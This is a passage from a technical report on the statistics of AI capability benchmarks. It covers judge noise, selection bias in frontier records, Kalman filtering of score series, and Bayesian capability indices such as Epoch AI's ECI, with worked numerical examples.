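Smaller corrections are more typical. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points and changed the gaps between the 19 agents, but left their ranking almost unchanged.

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which adds two kinds of error. First, a judge may score the same answer differently each time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this inconsistency made up 44.7% of the variance in individual scores. Second, some judges are more generous than others. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on one benchmark to these differences when a single judge grades one answer per question. A judge's generosity distorts a comparison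 only if it favors one system over another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges, not questions, can reduce this error.

### Errors that replication cannot reveal

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, running it a thousand times gives a precise but wrong score. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, defines the true score as the average over hypothetical repetitions of the test (Truong and Koyejo, 2025, *AI Measurement Science*), so an error that recurs in every repetition counts as part of the true score rather than as measurement error.

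Replication reveals only the errors that come from what the analyst varied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink with more data from those that don't. Errors from the choice of questions, the wording of prompts and chance in each run shrink as the analyst averages over more questions, prompts and runs. The effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if the analyst tries several alternatives. Otherwise, the analyst should report separately how much the result depends on that choice. Errors in the human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons also recur in every run.

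The first group goes into σe. For the second, the analyst can recalculate the series under each plausible alternative and check whether a jump survives. The analyst should treat scores from before and after a major change to a benchmark as separate series unless someone has rerun the older systems. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now mark such changes in the version number. When they recalibrated its resource limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, they called the result version 4.0 instead of 3.1 because every system had to be run again.

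Measurement error is hard to isolate without replication, as data from a large leaderboard show. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It attributed 43% of the variance to differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect comparisons between models tested on the same ones. Who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4% and its type of tuning for 2%. Combinations of these factors accounted for another 27%, leaving 15% unexplained.

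The unexplained 15% mixes measurement error with real differences between individual models, because the data had only one score per model and benchmark. It is therefore not an estimate of σe², but at most a rough ceiling on the error that is independent from one score to the next. Hardy and colleagues think the variance between contributors reflects differences in training data, computing power and tuning methods, so it is not simply error either. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, which used three runs, notes that a design with a single run cannot measure its own noise.

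### From score error to capability error

An error of 3 percentage points can mean a small or a large error in capability, depending on where the score lies. Capability-index models usually connect the two with an S-shaped curve:

s = 1/[1 + exp(−α(C − D))]

Here C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the steepness of the curve. The slope at any point is αs(1 − s). Dividing the score error σs by this slope gives the approximate capability error:

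σC ≈ σs/[αs(1 − s)]

The value of s(1 − s) falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, so the same score error translates into a capability error 5.3 times as large. A benchmark therefore measures capability accurately only within a certain range. On a test that is much too easy or much too hard, systems of quite different capability get nearly the same score.

A calculation with Epoch AI's public code illustrates this for the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 on the ECI, and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4. These figures imply an α of about 0.2 and a score error of about 3.8 percentage points. The formula also gives equal errors in both directions, which is inaccurate near the top of the curve. Lowering the 95% score by 3.8 percentage points lowers the capability estimate by about 3 index points, while raising it by the same amount adds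 about 7.

The calculation assumes the score error is the same everywhere on the curve. According to the paper, this assumption is not very good near the ends, where scores vary less. If the error followed the binomial formula instead, an uncertainty of 0.75 at 50% would grow to only about 1.7 at 95%.

The figure of 0.75 may be too small. It comes from the scatter of scores around the fitted curve, and an error that affects all systems equally would move the curve without adding to the scatter. The private set has only 41 problems, so the binomial standard error at 50% is 7.8 percentage points, about twice the scatter. That would make the uncertainty about 1.5 index points. The 0.75 figure is better for comparing releases on this one benchmark, and the 1.5 figure is better for estimating how they would do on similar problems.

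### How lucky errors enter a frontier series

A simple case shows how large the upward bias of a frontier series can be. Suppose ten successive releases have the same capability, and each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The second release has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. After the first release, a chart of the frontier would therefore show an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.9, advances, even though capability had not improved. The final record would be 1.5 points too high on average.

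The effect is weaker when progress is fast compared with the error. If a new release's true capability is 2 points above the current record score, it will almost always set a new record, and the average error among those records is only 0.06 points. If its true capability equals the record score, it sets a new record only when its error is positive, so the average error is 0.8 points. A release whose true capability is 2 points below the record score sets a new record only 2.3% of the time, but the average error is then 2.4 points. Each record inflated by error also raises the score that the next release must beat, so a real improvement may not appear on the frontier.

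A similar selection can happen before the frontier is drawn. When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI's index uses the highest. This is reasonable if one setting brings out more of the model's ability. But if five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be too high by 1.16 standard errors on average. In practice, the settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the bias should be smaller. An analyst can remove the part of the bias due to chance between runs by running the winning setting again and using only the new result.

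Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on their leaderboard by an estimate of general ability that adjusted for tuning and contributor. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. This fits the kind of selection described above, but luck is not the only possible explanation. The new ranking also measures something slightly different from the average score, so some of the models that fell may have been unusually good at particular benchmarks.

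## Fitting a trend with a Kalman filter

Once an analyst has estimated the measurement error, the next task is to infer capability from each new score. Taking every score at face value keeps all the error, while averaging many scores removes most of it but blurs real changes. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gives the best compromise if capability follows a random walk and the analyst knows the variances of e and w.

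### Constant and changing drift

The simpler of two common models is the pair of equations already introduced, with a constant drift, d. Without the drift, the model is called the local level model, or "random walk plus noise". Commandeur and Koopman, in *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis*, assume that e and w are normal with constant variances, and independent over time and of each other.

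Fitting a straight line to scores by release date assumes that all deviations from the line are temporary, so a release 2 points above the trend has no bearing on the next one. In a random walk, a real deviation lasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes how METR fits a line. METR treats the estimated horizons of 15 frontier systems as exact and regresses their logarithms on release date, which gives an R² of 0.98. This does not show that a line is the right model. Fifteen releases from the running example, which is a random walk, would typically also give an R² of about 0.98, because steady growth dominates both series.

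The evidence from other technologies favors the random walk. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. A random walk with drift forecast those costs more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

The second model lets the drift change too:

x(t) = x(t−1) + b(t−1) + w(t)

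b(t) = b(t−1) + z(t)

Here b is the current drift and z is its change from one release to the next. A changing drift seems to suit the ECI, whose frontier sped up from 6 points a year to 14, but it adds a third variance to estimate. The filter also adapts slowly if that variance is small. Suppose z has a standard deviation of 0.1 points per release and the other variances are those of the running example. A score 3 points above its prediction then raises the estimated level by about 1.96 points and the estimated drift by 0.18 points per release. If the true drift changed suddenly, the estimated drift would take eight releases to move halfway to the new value, which is more than a year and a half at five releases a year.

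### Prediction, surprise, gain and update

Write m(t) for the estimate of capability after release t, and P(t) for the variance of its error. In the model with constant drift, the analyst makes four calculations for each new release:

prediction = m(t−1) + d

surprise v(t) = y(t) − prediction

gain K(t) = [P(t−1) + σw²] / [P(t−1) + σw² + σe²]

m(t) = prediction + K(t) × v(t)

The denominator of the gain is the variance of the surprise, F(t), which combines the error in the previous estimate, the irregular progress since then and the error in the new score. The gain is the share of this variance that comes from uncertainty about capability. If the new score were exact, the gain would be 1 and the estimate would equal the score, while a very noisy score would give a gain close to zero and leave the estimate near the prediction. After the update, the variance of the estimate is P(t) = K(t)σe².

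If the two variances stay the same, the gain soon settles at a value that depends only on their ratio, q = σw²/σe²:

K = [√(q² + 4q) − q]/2

In the running example q is 1, so the steady gain is 0.618, and a surprise of 3 points moves the estimate by about 1.85 points. The gain would be 0.39 if q were 0.25, and 0.83 if q were 4.

The estimate is then a weighted average of all the scores so far, after adjusting the earlier ones for drift. The newest score has a weight of 0.618, the one before it 0.236 and the one before that 0.090. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) compares the filter with fixed weights of this kind. The two differ at the start of a series, and the difference fades most slowly when q is small. An analyst with a short series and noisy scores should therefore calculate the gain at every step instead of using its steady value.

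### Five releases by hand

Suppose the invented series of four releases gains a fifth, E, with a true capability of 109 and an error of +1, so it scores 110. The analyst knows that the drift is 2 and both variances are 1, but knows nothing about capability before release A. The first estimate is therefore A's score, 99, with a variance of 1.

The prediction for B is 99 + 2 = 101, and its score of 105 is a surprise of 4. The gain is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.667, so the estimate rises by 2.67 points from the prediction, to 103.67. The other releases work in the same way:

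| Release | Score | Prediction | Surprise | Gain | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate | True capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | | | 1 | 99 | 100.18 | 100 |
| B | 105 | 101 | +4 | 0.667 | 103.67 | 103.36 | 103 |
| C | 105 | 105.67 | −0.67 | 0.625 | 105.25 | 104.91 | 105 |
| D | 105 | 107.25 | −2.25 | 0.619 | 105.86 | 106.36 | 106 |
| E | 110 | 107.86 | +2.14 | 0.618 | 109.18 | 109.18 | 109 |

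A smoothed estimate also uses later scores. The analyst starts from the last filtered estimate and works backward:

smoothed(t) = m(t) + J(t) × [smoothed(t+1) − prediction(t+1)]

J(t) = P(t) / [P(t) + σw²]

For D, J is 0.619/1.619 = 0.382. The estimate for E was 1.32 points above its prediction, which suggests the estimate for D was too low. The analyst raises it by 0.382 × 1.32 = 0.51 points, to 106.36.

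*EM-KalmanNet* (2026) states that if the model is linear, the errors are normal and the analyst knows the parameters, the filter has the lowest possible mean squared error given the scores so far, and the smoother has the lowest given the whole series. In a long series with the running variances, the standard error is 1 point for a raw score, 0.79 for a filtered estimate and 0.67 for a smoothed estimate away from the ends. The smoothed estimates in the table are all within 0.4 points of the truth, which is closer than usual by chance.

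### Raw and filtered increments

| Step | True | Raw | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 6 | 4.67 | 3.18 |
| B to C | 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| C to D | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.45 |
| D to E | 3 | 5 | 3.32 | 2.82 |

With a threshold of 5 points, the false jump at B disappears from the filtered estimates, and so does most of the apparent stall after it.

In a long series, filtered increments have the same variance as true increments, σw², and are uncorrelated with their neighbors. If progress is normally distributed, filtered increments therefore differ from the drift by more than 3 points 0.27% of the time, as often as true increments do. Changes in raw scores differ from it by that much 8.3% of the time.

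But filtering does little to show which increments were large. The correlation between filtered and true increments is only 0.62, against 0.58 for raw increments. When a score is surprisingly high, the filter cannot yet separate real progress from error, so the filtered increment includes part of both. A real jump of 10 points above the drift would add 6.2 points to the filtered increment at that release, 2.4 to the next and 0.9 to the one after. Smoothed increments have a slightly higher correlation of 0.67, but they vary less than true increments, which makes them unsuitable for counting jumps.

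### Irregular dates, missing scores and unequal errors

AI companies release systems at irregular intervals. An analyst can allow for this by stating the drift and σw² per year and multiplying both by the time since the previous release. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) derives this extension to arbitrary intervals. The scaling assumes that irregular progress accumulates over time. If most of that irregularity came from decisions particular to each release, a fixed variance per release would be better.

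When a release has no score, the analyst makes a prediction and skips the update. *State Space Models*, a set of online notes, handles missing scores through the measurement equation. If C had no score, the prediction for D would be 107.67, and the gain at D would rise from 0.619 to 0.727 because the prediction would be less certain. This works only if the reason a score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been. A frontier series breaks that condition because it leaves out releases that set no record, so the filter should run on all comparable releases.

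To account for unequal precision, σe² can differ for each release. The first four releases on the ECI's reasoning-model frontier illustrate both adjustments. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each score, and dividing the interval's width by 3.29 gives an approximate standard deviation for the error. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year and assumes an annual process variance of 5, which is the running example's variance of 1 per release at five releases a year.

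| Release | Days since previous | Score | Error SD | Prediction | Surprise | Gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | | 136.64 | 1.5 | | | 1 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 96 | 142.67 | 0.85 | 140.32 | +2.35 | 0.84 | 142.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 144.63 | 1.4 | 146.27 | −1.64 | 0.50 | 145.45 |
| o3 | 16 | 147.06 | 0.96 | 146.06 | +1.00 | 0.57 | 146.63 |

The gain is highest for o1 because its score is fairly precise and the estimate before it was not. The trend accounts for 3.68 of the 6.03 points between o1-mini and o1, so the surprise is much smaller than the raw increase. These figures are only illustrative because the intervals are not symmetric, the errors are probably correlated, and Epoch AI estimated the trend partly from these same releases.

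An analyst who has the result for every question can use those results instead of the overall score. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of educational data, converts groups of right and wrong answers into approximately normal observations that a Kalman smoother can use. The variance of each observation is 1/Σp(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer. For 200 questions, the standard error on the log-odds scale is 0.14 when p is 50% and 0.32 when p is 95%. The filter's gain is therefore smaller on a nearly saturated benchmark.

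### Filters in AI evaluation

No published study appears to have applied a Kalman filter to a series of AI capability scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the model behind the ECI, first estimates each system's capability and then the yearly rate of improvement. METR also works in two steps.

The most similar methods are the rating systems that rank chatbots from head-to-head comparisons. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines four of them. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model's new rating is its old rating plus a fixed gain times the surprise, which is the difference between the actual and expected result. Glicko-2 also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and TrueSkill gives every rating a normal distribution. According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026), allowing for error in the estimated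 skills turns Elo into a simplified Kalman filter. However, these systems update each model's rating from one match to the next and do not estimate a trend across releases.

### Estimating the two variances

So far the analyst has known σw² and σe². When they are unknown, the filter can also help to estimate them, and Hamaker and Berkhout note that psychologists often use it for this purpose. If the model is right, each surprise is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of F(t). The log-likelihood of the whole series is therefore:

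log L = −½ Σ [log 2πF(t) + v(t)²/F(t)]

The analyst runs the filter with many pairs of variances and keeps the pair with the highest likelihood. The likelihood falls if the variances are too small, because the prediction errors are then improbably large, or if they are too big, because the model then spreads probability over scores that never occur. *EM-KalmanNet* describes the classical alternative, which alternates between smoothing the series and re-estimating the parameters from the result.

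Applied to the five invented releases, maximum likelihood goes badly wrong. With the drift fixed at 2, three explanations of the scores compare as follows:

| Explanation | σw² | σe² | Likelihood relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All error | 0 | 3.2 | 1 |
| No error | 8.25 | 0 | 0.34 |
| True values | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

The best estimate of the process variance is zero, which would mean that capability never departs from its trend. Assuming no measurement error instead makes the scores only three times less probable, but implies that capability departs from the trend by more than 3 points at 30% of releases. The true values have the lowest likelihood of the three, but the differences are too small to rule out any of them.

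The drift is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond estimate it as the average increment, which depends only on the first and last observations. For these five releases, that estimate would be (110 − 99)/4 = 2.75 points, not 2.

The estimate of σw² improves slowly as the series gets longer. With the running variances, an analyst needs about 44 increments before the standard error of the estimate falls to half the true value of σw². The ECI's reasoning-model frontier has twelve increments, which is far too few.

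### Simulations from ecology

Ecologists have studied this problem closely because they often use state-space models for noisy counts and animal tracks. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues, 2015) simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations each. The standard deviation of the measurement error was always 0.1, while that of the process variation ranged from 0.01 to 1. In the main simulations, the latent quantity kept 70% of its value from one step to the next, whereas in a random walk it would keep all of it.

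Auger-Méthé and colleagues estimated the latent values twice, once with the true parameters and once with parameters estimated from the data. In 29.6% of the series, using estimated parameters made the errors more than 50% larger. The problem was worst when measurement error exceeded process variation, which is when an analyst most needs the model. In many problematic series, the estimated measurement error was close to zero, so the estimated latent values followed the observations.

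This happened because the likelihood was sometimes flat and sometimes had two peaks. When plotted against both standard deviations, it could form a diagonal ridge, along which a larger value of one made up for a smaller value of the other. The ridge disappeared when Auger-Méthé and colleagues gave the model the true latent values. Bayesian estimates with vague priors were often just as biased, but they would have given an analyst less warning because the posterior had a single peak and no estimates were at zero.

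A random walk, which is the model for capability, caused fewer problems, but some estimates still fell to zero when the measurement error was ten times the process variation. In the main model, even 500 observations did not solve the problem when the error was at least five times the process variation. Errors in capability series are probably closer in size to the real irregularities, which should help, but these series have about a tenth as many observations as the main simulations.

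The same failure appeared in real data. Auger-Méthé and colleagues tracked 15 polar bears on drifting sea ice to estimate how far each had moved by its own effort. For three bears, the estimated error in the ice data was almost zero, although they had been on much the same ice as the others. Those three also seemed to have moved unusually far. An estimated error of zero for one AI developer's releases should be just as suspect if every developer used the same benchmark.

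### Fixing the error variance

When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed the measurement error at its true value, the share of badly estimated series fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. They also cite work showing that several counts per survey can be more useful than a longer series. This is encouraging for measuring AI progress, because rerunning a dozen evaluations is much quicker than waiting years for another thirty releases.

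Fixing σe² removes the ambiguity between the two variances, but σw² is still hard to estimate from few releases. With σe² fixed at 1, the best estimate of σw² from the five invented releases is just under 5, with a 95% interval from zero to about 42. With many releases, bringing the standard error of σw² down to half its true value takes about 30 increments if σe² is fixed, compared with 44 if it isn't.

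The fixed value of σe² also has to be right. An analyst who measured only the variation between runs could easily set it too low. If the analyst sets it at 0.5 when it is really 1, the estimate of σw² in a long series settles at 1.62 instead of 1, and the probability of a change more than 3 points from the drift seems to be 1.8% instead of 0.27%. If the analyst sets σe² too high, at 2, the estimate of σw² settles at 0.70, and large changes look too rare.

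If all releases share part of their error, that part cancels when one score is subtracted from the next, so the analyst should enter only the variance of the remaining error as measurement noise. With a total error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of different releases, the value to enter is 0.5, and the steady-state gain rises to 0.73.

### The sign of the moving average

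The model also makes a prediction that an analyst can check against data. In terms of the filter's surprises, each observed increment is:

y(t) − y(t−1) = d + v(t) − (1 − K) v(t−1)

This is a first-order moving average, a series in which each value is a new shock plus a fraction of the previous shock. In the running example the fraction is −0.382, which gives the correlation of −1/3 between neighboring increments.

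The sign of the coefficient θ depends on the convention used. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) adds θ times the previous shock, and shows that a random walk plus noise must then have a θ between −1 and 0. Pollock's *The IMA Model* subtracts that term, so the same series has a positive θ. In the running example, θ is −0.382 under the first convention and +0.382 under the second.

This matters for Farmer and Lafond's study, which offers the best evidence on whether measurement error explains the volatility of technological progress. They fitted a moving-average model to yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and settled on a θ of 0.63. Their equation adds the θ term, so the correlation between successive changes is +0.45, whereas independent measurement error produces a negative correlation. If the equation subtracted the term, the correlation would be −0.45, and independent measurement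 error would account for about 90% of the variance.

The sign of θ is more certain than its value of 0.63. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five previous yearly changes. They then chose the θ that best reproduced the size of the forecast errors, rather than estimating it directly from the yearly changes. With θ at zero, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. Some other departure from the model, such as a change in trend, could have made the forecasts worse and so raised θ.

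Direct estimates for the individual technologies were lower. Eight of the 53 were stuck at +1 or −1, which usually means the estimation failed. Of the other 45, 35 were positive, and the average was 0.27. The estimates for computer hardware were mostly small: 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for memory chips and −0.15 for hard disks.

Farmer and Lafond suggest that part of the correlation comes from averaging, since many of their data points are average costs over a year. If a cost follows a random walk within each year, successive changes in its yearly average have a correlation of 1/4. This corresponds to a θ of 0.27, which is close to the direct estimates. Averaging alone could therefore explain the correlation for the typical technology, although not all the series consist of averages.

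Independent measurement error is thus a poor explanation for most of the volatility in these data. Some error could still be present, hidden by a stronger positive correlation between real changes. Suppose real changes follow a moving average in which only neighboring years are correlated, so the correlation cannot exceed one half. Independent error could then account for at most 5% of the variance if θ is 0.63, and at most about 26% if θ is 0.25. These limits would be looser if real changes were correlated over longer periods.

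The result does not carry over directly to AI, because a cost in dollars is easier to measure than capability and a benchmark score is not a yearly average. But it shows that a correlation near zero is weak evidence that scores are accurate. If an analyst averages capability scores by quarter or year, the effects of averaging and measurement error on the correlation can cancel out.

Farmer and Lafond also tested whether heavy-tailed shocks could explain the large forecast errors. They simulated random walks with shocks from Student's t distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom. The heavy tails increased forecast errors mainly over short periods, whereas the real errors were too large over long periods as well, so they concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails. The test is not very sensitive to rare jumps because it compares average squared errors, and because the forecasts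 use standard deviations estimated from only five changes, which gives the scaled errors a heavy-tailed distribution even when the shocks are normal.

They also found that technologies that improved faster were more volatile (R² = 0.87), which suggests that σw may not be constant. If the same is true of AI, an analyst who lets the drift rise should consider letting the process variance rise too.

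### Checking the surprises

If the fitted model is right, the standardized surprises, v(t)/√F(t), have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another. Departures from this give some indication of what is wrong:

| Pattern in the standardized surprises | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mean well above or below zero | Drift too low or too high |
| Average square well above 1 | Variances too small, or a few exceptional releases |
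| Negative correlation between neighbors | Gain too high, usually because σe² is too small |
| Positive correlation between neighbors | Gain too low, or a changing drift |
| Larger surprises after long gaps | Process variance growing faster with time than assumed |

These checks have little power in short series. The surprises for the invented releases B to E, divided by their standard deviations, are 2.31, −0.41, −1.39 and 1.32. Their average square is 2.3. The variances in this example are exactly right, and an average at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Auger-Méthé and colleagues recommend simulating a few hundred series from the fitted model and refitting the model to each one. The spread of the new estimates shows how much an analyst can learn from a series of that length.

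Farmer and Lafond's forecasts are a stricter check because each used only the data available at the time. An analyst of capability scores could do the same by refitting the trend model before each release and recording the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

The surprises that follow a very high score help show whether it was a real jump or an error. Suppose the filter has reached its steady gain and a score is 3 points higher than predicted. The estimate rises by 1.85 points. If the 3 points were real progress, the estimate is still 1.15 too low, and the next surprise will average +1.15. If they were error, the estimate is 1.85 too high, and the next surprise will average −1.85. These averages are 3 points apart, nearly twice the standard deviation of a surprise, so the next release is often a good indication of which case is true. Later releases add much less, because the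 averages are only 1.1 points apart by the second release.

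## Combining many benchmarks in a hierarchical Bayesian model

A Kalman filter needs scores on one scale, but AI releases usually have scores on several benchmarks, and two releases a few years apart may share no benchmarks. To build a series, an analyst has to estimate the capability of every system and the difficulty of every benchmark together.

### One scale for many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used the same S-shaped curve as the ECI:

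score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function given earlier, not a standard deviation, and C, D and α are again capability, difficulty and slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. For example, Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A system therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

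An analyst can compare the difficulty of two benchmarks using systems that were tested on both. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 and a system scores 80% on one and 30% on the other, the second is about 11 points harder. The analyst can then compare an old system tested only on the easier benchmark with a new one tested only on the harder one.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out systems with three or fewer scores. They then used least squares, which finds the parameter values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty for large values.

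The scores alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This left 253 unknowns: 179 capabilities, plus a slope and a difficulty for each of the other 37 benchmarks.

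The ECI instead fixes the scores of two systems at 130 and 150. If the model underestimates the distance between them by 10%, every increment on the ECI scale is about 11% too large. The slope of the trend increases by the same factor, so the error doesn't affect a jump stated in years of progress.

New data can also change old increments, because the model re-estimates everything together. In an Epoch AI dataset from 2025, the best version of o1 was 4.0 points above the best version of o1-mini. In the September 2026 data, the gap was 6.0 points. Part of the change may come from how Epoch AI treated different reasoning settings, which had separate values in the older data. But with a threshold of 5 points, this increment, the largest on the reasoning-model frontier, counts as a jump only in the newer data.

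The S-shaped curve is another assumption. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864). Going from 90% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 55% on the straight line, but 3.7 times as much on the S-shaped curve. The capability gain inferred from a jump in score on a nearly saturated benchmark therefore depends on which curve is used, and the data barely distinguish the two.

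### What the published error bars represent

The error bars in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how far one system's capability can move before the model's total loss, mainly its squared prediction error, rises by 5%. They measure how sensitive the fit is to changes in that capability, and do not give a range that contains the true capability with a known probability.

Under the usual assumptions of least squares, moving one capability by one standard error while holding the rest fixed raises the squared error by about one part in 1,071, where 1,071 is the number of scores minus the number of unknowns. A 5% rise therefore corresponds to about √(0.05 × 1,071), or 7.3, standard errors. Adding scores for other systems also widens the bars, which is wrong because the evidence about this system is the same. The added scores increase the total loss, so a 5% rise allows a larger movement.

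The researchers also refitted the model 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, which tests the trend more than the results for single systems. Across these refits, the estimated rate of improvement had a median of 0.54 units a year and a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

The model's typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points. The limited number of questions explains only a small part of this, since even a benchmark as small as GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, has a standard error of about 3 points. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in test setup and the particular strengths of each system. In a capability index, e therefore includes real differences in ability that a single number cannot represent.

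Epoch AI computed the ECI intervals in earlier sections with a bootstrap, refitting the index to 500 resampled datasets. Unlike the 5% bars, bootstrap intervals estimate sampling error, but they can be erratic when a system has few scores. The interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 140.52 to 157.77 around an estimate of 143.82, probably because one or two unusual scores dominate some of the samples.

### What a Bayesian version adds

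Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) gives two reasons: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between systems.

The new model estimates a noise level, σb, for each benchmark. It assumes that scores follow a Beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the predicted score, then:

standard deviation of the score = 2σb√[μ(1 − μ)]

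This equals σb at a score of 50% and falls to 0.44σb at 95%, whereas least squares assumes constant noise.

Many benchmarks have too few scores to estimate their noise reliably. With only two scores, some combination of slope and difficulty fits them exactly, so a model with no constraint on the noise level would set it to zero and give that benchmark unlimited weight. State-space models fail in a similar way when they estimate a measurement error of zero.

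Partial pooling makes a benchmark's noise estimate less dependent on its own scores when it has few of them. The model assumes that the noise levels of all benchmarks come from a shared distribution, whose center and spread it also estimates. Suppose the typical noise level is 10 percentage points, and about two-thirds of benchmarks lie between 6 and 16. A new benchmark has five scores, which happen to lie only about 2 points from their predictions. Partial pooling gives it a noise level of about 3.2 points, between the 2 points estimated from its own scores alone and the typical 10. With 50 such scores, the estimate would be 2.1, because the benchmark's own data would outweigh the shared distribution.

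Epoch AI pools the slopes in the same way, but not the capabilities. Each capability has a flat prior, which makes every value in a wide range equally likely before any scores are included. The model also does not use release dates or developers, so it does not pull the capability estimate for a surprising release toward the trend.

Fitting the model produces many draws, each a complete set of plausible values for every system and benchmark. To compare two releases, the analyst subtracts one capability from the other within each draw, so that errors they share cancel. In the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.16 points above GPT-5.4 Pro. The probability that the true gain exceeds 5 points would be 22% if their errors were independent and normal, and 14% if the errors instead had a correlation of one half. Neither figure accounts for how rare such jumps are.

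### Two benchmarks that disagree

Suppose that release C of the invented series, with a true capability of 105, is tested on two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 105 and a slope of 0.2. The noise level is 5 percentage points on benchmark P and 10 on benchmark Q. Near a score of 50%, these noise levels correspond to errors of about 1 and 2 points in estimated capability.

C scores 50% on P, which implies a capability of 105, and 69% on Q, which implies 109. The best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its error variance, so P counts four times as much as Q:

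(4 × 105 + 1 × 109)/5 = 105.8

The estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the analyst knows that release B was at 103, the increment is 6 points from Q alone, which is a jump, and 2.8 points from the two benchmarks together. Least squares weights both scores equally and puts C at 106.9.

The model gives Q less weight because Q is noisy, however high its score is. If Q were the precise benchmark and P the noisy one, the estimate would be 108.2. Whether a surprising score counts as progress therefore depends on the noise levels, which the model estimates from how well each benchmark agrees with the others. A benchmark that measured an unusual skill perfectly would agree poorly with the others, so the model would treat it as noisy and give less weight to a real breakthrough in that skill.

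The calculation also assumes that the errors on different benchmarks are independent. If Q's makers split it into two similar halves and the model treated each half as a separate benchmark with the old noise level, the estimate would rise to 106.3 without any new evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this weakness, which comes from using overall scores instead of answers to individual questions.

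### An index with four abilities

A Bayesian index from September 2026 replaces the single capability with four abilities. Its developers named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and legacy question answering. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The index also includes groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. This is partly why it uses several abilities, since many puzzles that are easy for people are hard for AI systems, and the reverse is true of some science questions.

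The data are very sparse for such a model. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without extra assumptions, different runs of the model converged on two different sets of abilities.

They therefore added two ordering priors. One requires stronger human groups to be at least as good as weaker ones at everything, so an expert can never rank below a generalist. The other weakly favors ranking each AI system above its predecessor in the same family, by an amount that grows with the time between them. The first prior alone did not resolve the disagreement, but with both, all ten runs produced the same four abilities.

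Even then, the runs split 6–4 between two placements of the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI systems, which differed mostly on the agentic scale. The results for frontier systems were the same under both, but the forecast dates for AI reaching various human levels differed by months to years. Both placements fit the scores equally well, and how often runs settle on each depends partly on where they start, so the split should not be read as odds of 60 to 40.

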